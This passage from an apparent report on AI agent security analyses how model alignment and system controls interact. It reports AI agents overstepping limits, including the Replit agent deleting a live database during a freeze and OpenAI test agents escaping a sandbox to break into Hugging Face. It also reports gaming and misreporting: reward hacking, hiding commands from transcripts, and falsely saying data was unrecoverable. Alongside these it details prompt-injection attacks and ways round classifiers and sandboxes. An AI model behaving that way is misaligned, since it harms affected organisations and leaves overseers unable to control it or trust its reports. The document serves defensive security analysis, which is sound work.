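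The ChatGPT attack lasted longer because it used the product's "Memories" feature, which stores facts and preferences for later conversations. An instruction planted in a document or website got the model to save a malicious memory. From then on, the macOS app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image. The system layer allowed outside text to change a store that the model treated as the user's own wishes, and it allowed the app to contact any server at any time. The model's best chance to prevent the harm was when it saved the memory. In later conversations, even a perfectly aligned model would have found the instruction among the user's preferences and had no reliable way to tell who had put it there.

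Claude Code did have a control at the right place. It asked the developer to approve many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its programmers had mistakenly exempted a common network diagnostic command. Instructions hidden in a code file got the model to read secret keys and leak them through that command. Either a model that ignored the hidden instructions or a stricter list of exempt commands would have prevented the leak. The paper classifies the case as a failure of least privilege and information flow, but not of complete mediation, since the check existed but applied the wrong rule.

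In each of these three attacks, both layers failed: the model gave way and the system let the action through. Harm required both failures, so preventing either would have been enough. For Claude Code, removing the exemption is a more predictable fix than further training.

In some of the other cases, the model was less at fault. In the DeepSeek attack, an uploaded file contained encoded text, and the model decoded it as instructed. The web page then ran the result as a program in the victim's browser, which gave the attacker the token that kept the victim logged in. Decoding text is an ordinary request, though a careful model might have noticed that the result was a malicious program. A web page that displayed the model's output as plain text would have been safe either way. The attack on command-line tools worked in much the same way, with a terminal in place of a browser.

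The Cursor attack also depended on the developer's settings. A malicious ticket in Jira, a program for tracking software tasks, got the coding agent to leak secrets from the developer's machine, and small changes of wording got past the model's built-in protections. The attack worked only if the developer had switched off approval for the Jira connection or had let the agent run commands automatically. These settings may be common because developers tire of approving each action.

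The paper argues that its principles could have prevented the attacks if vendors had applied them. It bases this judgement on reading the cases and doesn't test it by rebuilding any of the products with the missing control and repeating the attack. It also says that some remedies are partial. For Copilot, it recommends filtering links and requiring approval for access to sensitive data, but notes that nobody can list every safe web address. For Operator, it advises against asking users to confirm each new page, because they may lack the patience or knowledge to judge them.

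### Newer attacks and forged requests

Later attacks follow the same pattern. VentureBeat describes one against Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with files on the user's computer. The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated the attack within days of the product's launch in early 2026. The attacker's instructions were in a file that looked like a harmless guide for the agent. Once the file was in the user's folder, the instructions led Claude to send out confidential documents.

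Cowork ran in a sandbox that restricted its network access, but the list of permitted addresses included Anthropic's own servers, and the attack sent the documents there. A rule that checks only the address allows files to go to any account at that address. PromptArmor's attack worked on Claude Haiku, a small model, and then on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", thought Anthropic's advice to watch for suspicious actions was unfair to users who don't program.

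In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. The targets ranged from a browser assistant to an agent's memory. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that all four attacks exploit the same underlying flaw. People now give models access to their email, calendars and stored memories, along with the power to act, so mistakes that used to be embarrassing are now exploitable. Poisoned memory fits this description well, and the ChatGPT attack showed the same weakness in 2024.

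The browser attack fits it less well, because the model made no mistake. Manifold Security found that any other extension in the user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude for Chrome waits for the user's click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check whether the click came from a person, so another extension could forge the click and Claude would treat the request as genuine. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which Claude does the reading silently.

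Even a perfectly aligned model would have carried out the forged request, because it had every reason to think the user wanted the task done. Resistance to planted text doesn't help when an attacker can trigger the user's own buttons. The extension's ordinary code should have checked where the click came from, but it didn't. This is the problem of forged approval from the earlier discussion of authority, occurring in a released product.

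Model behaviour matters much more when the attacker is the user. Chowdhary recalls Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations. The hackers used the product without breaking into it, and its permissions couldn't help the victims because they protect the customer's files. If the model had detected the hackers' purpose and refused, they would have lost its help. Anthropic could also watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but each victim would still have needed its own defences against attackers with other tools.

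### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody has tried to trick it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored.

A perfectly aligned model would have obeyed the freeze, so this failure, unlike the Lilli breach, belongs to the model layer. But the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which would protect live data even if another agent ignored an instruction.

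In the March 2026 exposure at Meta, an employee acted on bad advice from an AI agent. According to The Information, a technology news site, an employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague gave it to the agent to analyse. The agent posted an answer without waiting for the colleague's approval. The employee who followed the advice made company and user data visible for about two hours to engineers who had no permission to see it.

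Alignment would have helped with only part of this. An agent that followed its user's wishes would have shown the draft to the colleague, who might have caught the mistake. But an aligned model can still be wrong, and a person could have given the same bad advice. A check on the change itself, such as a second person's review before anyone widens access to user data, would have worked in all of these cases.

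The Replit deletion would have failed if the agent had lacked permission to delete the data, just as an attacker's attempt would. Training a model to resist planted text doesn't help in these cases, because there is no planted text. Harm of this kind has also come from test environments, including three incidents that Anthropic found in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs.

Even a low rate of unprovoked mistakes matters, because any ordinary task can produce one, whereas an attacker has to plant something first. In OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in about 0.06% of them. At that rate, a company that gave its agents a million similar tasks a year would see about 630 such events. Most might do little harm, and OpenAI's tasks may not resemble another company's.

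### How reporting distorts the picture

These cases can't be used to estimate how often each layer fails, because reports cover attacks that worked, and a successful defence usually produces nothing to report. Suppose 1,000 poisoned emails reach the purchasing assistant in a year. The model ignores 990 of them, and a rule on recipients blocks nine of the ten forwarding calls that remain. The tenth causes a leak that becomes public, and investigators correctly find that both layers failed. Someone who reads only the incident report sees two layers that failed every time, although the model stopped 99% of the attacks and the rule stopped 90% of the rest.

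The Cathedral case is a rare exception because Anthropic described an attack that didn't work. If Cathedral had given up after failing for days against Anthropic's own software, the public might never have heard about the attempt.

Most of the known attacks were also demonstrations. Researchers or security companies carried out the Cathedral, Google, Lilli, Cowork and Chrome attacks, and Fowler found the Sears databases while looking for exposed data. Among the breaches by outsiders described here, only the reported access to Mythos involved people who kept using what they obtained. A demonstration shows that a real product has a weakness, but it doesn't show how often criminals find that weakness or what they do next. Researchers also choose where to look, since security companies want famous targets and bug bounties pay for flaws that their rules cover.

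The eleven-attack table has a particularly narrow base, since ten of the attacks come from one blog, Embrace The Red, which is also listed among the paper's author affiliations. Its writer, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, specialises in attacks that manipulate models. The table is good evidence about what goes wrong once a model has been deceived, but it can't show how common such attacks are compared with stolen passwords and open databases. Its tally of violated principles has the same limit. The tally also doesn't divide the failures between the two layers, because one attack can violate several principles.

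Mistakes that involve no attacker probably go unreported more often than either. A SQL injection flaw is easy to reproduce, and a researcher gains credit for publishing it. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, the company that gave it access is embarrassed and may restore a backup without telling anyone. The public learned of the Meta exposure from a news report, and of the Replit deletion because Lemkin chose to write about it.

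There is still little evidence of criminal prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for planting instructions aimed at AI agents. This shows intent, but the report gives no victim count or success rate. Victims may also be slow to notice an attack, because an agent can leak a file and still give its user a normal-looking answer.

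All eleven attacks in the table date from 2024 or 2025, and the Cowork test used a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Current models resist planted instructions much better, so some of these attacks would probably fail today at the first step. But a company that upgrades its model keeps the same permissions, including the list of allowed addresses, the administrator's token and the unprotected endpoints, until somebody changes them.

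## How does each layer change the strength of the other?

Controlled tests can show how much protection each layer normally gives, which readers can't learn from reports of incidents where both layers failed. A tester can attack one model with and without a product's safeguards, or put several models behind the same safeguards, and compare the results.

### The same model with safeguards on and off

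The largest published effect is for browser agents, which read web pages and click through them for a user. In May 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 129 simulated web tasks, attacking it ten times in each with planted instructions supplied by professional red-teamers. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attacks succeeded, and 81 tasks had at least one success. With safeguards, 0.5% of attacks succeeded, in five tasks. These rates count only the planted instructions that the model saw.

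The safeguards in Anthropic's agent products include probes, which are small detectors trained on the model's internal representations of what it reads. They flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In July, Anthropic tested newer models with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table gives success rates per attempt with the models' reasoning mode on.

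| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards of May 2026 | Auto mode, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | – | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | – | 0% |

Opus 5 with auto mode withstood every attack in all 129 tasks. If these tasks were a random sample of what browser agents face, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of tasks, at 95% confidence. The red-teamers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 with auto mode running might do better.

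Safeguards also vary a great deal in quality, and a product can have them switched on and still gain little protection. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment and compared two generations of safeguards. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%.

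Safeguards have also helped much less outside the browser. In coding tasks, probes cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 7.03% to 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5. When the agent operated a whole screen with mouse and keyboard, Opus 4.8's rate fell only from 7.14% to 5.11%. An attacker given 200 attempts at each screen task broke about as many tasks with safeguards as without. VentureBeat reports a somewhat better result for the older Opus 4.6, with safeguards reducing the share of tasks broken within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

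For other companies' models, comparable pairs are scarce. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks through connected applications, and only ones OpenAI already knew. The best pair for an OpenAI model comes from a test that its competitor Anthropic paid for. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs ran 720 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and no reviewer, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

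### What the harness tells the model

Some parts of the system layer work by changing what the model tries to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned target. Running the model in ChatGPT's production harness with its system prompt could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

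Another passage of the same account gives a similar figure, under 1% of the baseline, but attributes it to the Codex harness and calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI doesn't publish the baseline rate or the number of runs, so a hundredfold fall could mean from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. The comparison also changed the harness and the prompt together. In AISI's simulation of an accidental internet connection, a clearer scope cut attacks on outside projects from 12% of runs to 0.4%, which suggests that wording alone can produce much of the reduction.

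Because the effect is this large, a model's behaviour in ChatGPT is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's baseline used the short, generic prompts it gives research models. If a company rents the same model and writes three lines of instructions for its purchasing assistant, that assistant may be closer to the baseline than to ChatGPT.

### A different model behind the same safeguards

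With auto mode on, the choice of model hardly mattered in the browser test. Opus 4.8, which failed 31.5% of the time by itself, let through one attack in 1,290 attempts, and Sonnet 5, which failed less than 1% of the time by itself, let none through. The choice mattered a great deal with the May 2026 safeguards, under which Sonnet 4.6 still failed in 23.6% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 0.5%.

In the Trajectory Labs test, changing the model made more difference than adding a guard. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks switched off, compared with 5.83% for Sol with its reviewer running. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, but the success rate was already so low that auto mode could reduce it only slightly. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser tools, but their harnesses differed,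 so the models may not account for the whole gap.

Upgrading to a newer model doesn't always lower *p*, the chance that a planted instruction works on the model. In the browser test without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed about five times as often as Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scored better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's alignment measures, including honesty about its own work and avoidance of reckless actions, yet attacks in coding tasks succeeded three times as often against it. Conversely, Fable 5.1 resisted injection better than its predecessors, but when Anthropic released it, the company raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. Alignment in the broad sense and resistance to planted text are different properties, so a customer can infer little about *p* from a report that a new model is better aligned.

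Customers also change models themselves. Fine-tuning on a company's own data can weaken the refusals and resistance that the developer trained in, and its other effects are hard to predict. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared official open models with versions whose refusals had been removed, using the same harness on 30 small tasks of finding and checking software flaws. The altered Gemma 4 31B succeeded 14.0% of the time, against 0.7% for the official version. The altered Qwen2.5-Coder did worse than the official one (2.0% against 5.3%), and the altered Llama 3.1 couldn't use the tools properly. Neither Gemma version refused anything or took an unsafe action, and the gap between them also appeared on ordinary coding tasks, so the alteration had evidently changed more than refusals. David and Gervais therefore want alignment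 effects measured in the complete system.

A safeguard can make a product less aligned. When classifiers flag a request to Opus 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic found that this combination was slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 is the less aligned model. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, because Opus 4.8 is also less capable of doing harm.

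### A simple risk model

The arithmetic for the email assistant covered one route, a poisoned email that gets past both layers. A fuller version adds the breaches that never involve the model:

*R* = *n* · *p* · *q* · *L* + *B*

Here *R* is the expected yearly loss, *n* is the number of hostile inputs, *p* is the chance that a given input hijacks the model, and *q* is the chance that the controls then fail. *L* is the loss from each successful attack, written *D* earlier. *B* is the expected loss from everything that bypasses the model, such as Lilli's unprotected endpoints or the open Sears databases.

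Suppose a company receives 10,000 hostile inputs a year and its controls miss 5% of hijackings. If *p*, the share of hostile inputs that hijack the model, is 2%, there are 200 hijackings and ten successful attacks. With a better model and *p* at 0.2%, there are 20 hijackings and one successful attack. Assume that each successful attack costs $100,000 and that *B*, the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, is $500,000 (both figures are invented). The total expected loss then falls from $1.5 million to $600,000. This is a 60% reduction from a model that is ten times as resistant, because *B* stays the same.

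The better model also changes which repairs are worth paying for. A hijacking control that halves *q* saves $500,000 a year with the older model and $50,000 with the better one. Ordinary security work that halves *B* saves $250,000 a year with either. After the upgrade, the security work therefore saves five times as much as the control, which had been the better purchase.

This calculation assumes that *q* and *L* stay the same when the model improves. The table shows what happens if one of them rises.

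| Case | Successful attacks a year | Loss from hijacking | *B* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, *p* = 2%, *q* = 5% | 10 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Better model, *p* = 0.2%, *q* = 5% | 1 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Better model, but *q* = 40% | 8 | $800,000 | $500,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Better model, but *L* = $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |

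### When the guard shares the model's blind spots

A better model can raise *q* from 5% to 40% without any change to the guard. Suppose the older model's 200 hijackings consist of 180 crude attacks and 20 skilled ones. The guard misses ten of them, two crude and eight skilled, so *q* is 5%. The better model resists every crude attack but is still hijacked by the 20 skilled ones. The guard misses the same eight, so *q* is now 40%. Hijackings have fallen from 200 to 20, but successful attacks have fallen only from ten to eight.

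The formula is still correct in that case, because *q* is defined as the chance of failure given a hijacking. It would be a mistake to measure *q* with one model and reuse it with another, or to test the guard on a random collection of attacks instead of those that have already hijacked the model. If the guard is a similar model, trained on similar data with similar methods, there is more reason to expect the same wording to mislead both.

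In Anthropic's browser figures, *q* varies with the model. Dividing the rate with safeguards by the rate without them gives a rough estimate of *q*. With the May 2026 safeguards, it is about 2% for Opus 4.8, 11% for Opus 4.7, 41% for Mythos Preview and 47% for Sonnet 4.6. A guard with a fixed miss rate would have produced similar numbers for all four models. Mythos Preview resisted most attacks by itself, so its figure could be high because only the harder attacks got past it. That can't explain the figure for Sonnet 4.6, which resisted the fewest. Each model may also have had its own probes, so the comparison isn't exact.

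The designers of auto mode tried to reduce shared failures by restricting what the guard, a classifier, reads. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier was a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. Attackers hijacked that model in half of the browser attempts above, so relying on it to judge text written to deceive it would be risky. The classifier therefore receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but no web pages, files or other tool results. If a planted paragraph gets the agent to post a password file to a strange address, the classifier receives the tool call without the paragraph, and the user's messages contain no request to post the file.

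The classifier doesn't see the agent's own explanations. An agent trying to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved it, and a similar model might accept that claim. The drawback of hiding the explanations is that if the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

Even with this design, the classifier can make the same mistake as the agent about what the user has permitted. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the classifier had let through, and in most of them the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. Both the agent and the classifier treat the request as permission. Neither has information about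 what the user is willing to lose, and checking the same request a second time doesn't provide it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

A fixed rule on recipients doesn't share the model's blind spots. But *q* still depends partly on the model, because an agent pursuing a goal can look for gaps in the rule. In internal use, Anthropic saw Opus 5 or its early versions try to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

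### A model in place of human approval

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. It replaces many approval prompts, which users accept 97% of the time by Anthropic's latest count. Anthropic tested whether people catch harmful commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers. In each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

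The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no code to lose, so the result probably understates how carefully an engineer would guard a live database. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline, because the stakes were equally low throughout the session.

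In the published counts, people and auto mode's classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5.2%). Adding one of these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the failures had been independent, the share would have reached about 90.5%, which is still a small gain because the testers caught so few commands overall.

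The classifier's error rate depends on the test. Anthropic's first tests used actions from its own employees' sessions and synthetic attempts at data theft. Later, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of them, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much tougher outside test that used ambiguous requests about operating software systems.

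| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions it missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in the study of testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after strengthening | 7% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 81% is partly due to the design of auto mode, which lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, on the reasoning that the user can review and undo such edits. Many of the risky changes in the test were edits of this kind. In reference monitor terms, this is a failure of complete mediation, and a more accurate classifier would not fix it.

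Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences between the users or their tasks.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, and "arguably a regression" for those who had reviewed every action carefully. The study of testers suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

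### Does trust in the model widen its access?

In the worked example, a tenfold rise in *L* cancels the gain from the better model. Anthropic's account of giving Claude wider access as it became more dependable suggests *L* does rise, but it describes only one company.

Many Claude Code users remove limits on what it can do. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

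These numbers are consistent with the idea that trust widens access, but equally consistent with approval fatigue. A user who finds the model no more reliable than before might still write a rule to stop the approval requests. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to compare the permissions that similar users grant before and after a model upgrade, or give randomly chosen users a better model without telling them. No developer has published either comparison, although the companies that run these agents have the records needed for the first.

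Auto mode both restricts and expands an agent's access. While it runs, it suspends the user's broadest permission rules, so commands that used to run unchecked go to the classifier. But it also makes leaving an agent unsupervised practical. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Martin Emde, who works on AI developer tools at one customer and has started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December. His work across several code repositories used to stall on requests for folder access and now runs without interruption. Other jobs gather notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira unattended. The classifier blocked an action in about 10% of his team's sessions, but each session could also reach more than a supervised one would have.

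The study of testers gives a rough idea of how much extra access the guard can offset. People missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11.0%, so *q* is about eight times smaller with auto mode. If a company moves from inattentive approval to auto mode and changes nothing else, its expected loss from such commands falls by that factor. If it also gives the agent access to eight times as much value, the expected loss returns to its original level. A company whose staff had been reading the prompts carefully can add less access before its expected loss exceeds the original level.

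One action that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic shows how large *L* can become. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods (small units of computing in a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands in time, but the agent's credentials evidently covered all of those machines. A token limited to the agent's own job would have capped the damage even if the classifier had missed the commands.

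Companies tend to loosen permissions further after months without an accident, but when accidents are rare and large, those months are weak evidence of safety. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that AI risk in general can keep rising until a disaster happens, and that "no big disaster yet" is only modest reassurance. A company with a 5% yearly chance of a ruinous leak has an even chance of going more than 13 years without one.

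Wider access also raises *B*. Every application connected to the purchasing assistant needs a stored credential. An intruder who steals one through a vendor's software can use it without interacting with the model, so the model's resistance to manipulation offers no protection, even if that resistance is why the company granted the access.

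## What happens when a capable model works around its confinement?

In the cases so far, the controls around a model failed because somebody chose a bad rule or a guard missed something. Controls can also fail because the model keeps trying to get past them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did this for days and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of the hosting company Hugging Face.

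### How a package service became a way out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which agents retrieve hidden flags. To measure its models' full capability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards used in its products, including the classifiers that block hacking requests. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no internet connection and no approved way to contact the others.

The agents still had to install software. OpenAI let them do this through Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages. Artifactory ran on OpenAI's network and could fetch packages from the internet. The agents logged in to it with a shared credential.

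Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring, starting with training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI reports that on May 8, an agent couldn't reach the Google Drive files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to break into Artifactory to get internet access. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing scientific file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. By May 26, agents could make Artifactory send requests to any internet address.

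Artifactory had become a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. It had permission to use the internet and the agents didn't, so they got it to use the internet for them.

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools picked up signs of this well before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some unauthorised internet access | The leaders of the July response didn't know about the board |
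| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and staff on call advised that it needn't stop |
| July 5 | Artifactory had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found an unauthorised administrator account | They rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the flaw behind the account, and testing resumed on July 7 |
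| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory's credentials | OpenAI stopped the runs |

The June responders noticed that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The rebuild erased the board, but agents regained internet access just after midnight on July 8 and had a new board running that day.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

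On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small computing unit to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

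Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. While investigating that day's alert, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

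### What went wrong in the models

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how OpenAI would score their exercise. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents had already found a way to cheat. Within four hours, they had developed a method that produced the correct flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and thought the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first day, and the attack did not raise their scores.

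OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misalignment behind the incident. The first is reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. Training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. For example, one agent was asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test setup to copy the original and received a high reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during a training run that contributed to the research model.

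The other patterns are persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and readily adopting goals from other agents. For example, one agent paused because its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

Unlike the email assistant in the earlier example, these agents had the facts that made their actions wrong. METR found that they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. Only three to six agents considered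 alerting a person, and none did.

METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR can't rule out that Sol misled the investigators. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR stands by its conclusions. The agreed scope didn't cover how well the safeguards or OpenAI's response worked, so the account of what failed in the system layer comes mainly from OpenAI.

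### What went wrong around them

In its account, OpenAI points to the shared credential, the indirect route to the internet through Artifactory, and its own slow response. The July repair shows why the indirect route mattered so much, because responders fixed the known flaw in Artifactory but kept the service, and the agents found another. After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment.

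OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor with hindsight. A monitor would have been only part of the solution, because people received an alert on June 27 and let the run continue. A newer rule addresses that problem more directly by requiring responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

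The safeguards in OpenAI's products would have flagged the agents' work, but they would also have blocked the assigned exercise. To measure a model's hacking ability, a developer has to switch off the classifiers that detect hacking, and then depends more on the sandbox to contain the model.

The agents' cooperation made the sandbox much weaker. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of finding a way out. If they work separately, about one will escape. If the first to succeed tells the others, there is about a 70% chance that all of them can escape. Testing one agent at a time would show only the 0.1% failure rate.

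Agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and all the cases were small, obvious trials. OpenAI reports that no such attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

### Can anyone contain a capable model?

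People who doubt containment can point out that the agents escaped a sandbox OpenAI had tested and validated, using flaws that nobody had known about, and that the rebuilt Artifactory kept them off the internet for less than two days. If models find flaws faster than engineers can repair them, safety must depend mostly on alignment, because the only lasting protection is a model that doesn't try to escape.

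*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds to this argument by identifying established principles that OpenAI hadn't fully applied. Blocking the agents' direct connections didn't achieve complete mediation, because Artifactory could still send requests for them. Letting separate runs write to the same storage violated secure information flow. Letting the agents use package-fetching access for any web request violated least privilege. The paper concludes that the containment was incomplete, and that its failure doesn't show containment is inherently ineffective.

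The response is convincing about the message board. METR notes that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to build it, so the agents didn't need a software flaw. Giving each run its own package store would have closed this channel, however capable the agents were.

The paper is less convincing about the escape to the internet. Once Artifactory stood between the agents and the internet, it was part of the trusted computing base, so a flaw in it was enough to defeat the sandbox. Artifactory is a large program with many functions, and nobody could have shown that it had no flaws. The paper accepts that containment is particularly difficult to build when it depends on such services. Its argument is also hard to disprove, because almost any breach can be described afterwards as a failure to apply some principle. OpenAI's new research environment will be a fairer test. It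 uses virtual machines for high-risk code and two separate layers of network isolation, and its designers assumed that agents might take over an entire cluster.

More fundamentally, developers can't rely on a model's alignment before they know how well it has worked. They have to run a model to find out how it behaves, and training produces many intermediate versions that have to run before their alignment is known. Some of these models are never meant for release, as was the case with OpenAI's research model.

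### Claude models on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for unintended internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, across six runs, in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The models' prompts said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment, had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything.

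In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with nearly the same name, and took data from it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 then used against a security company. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

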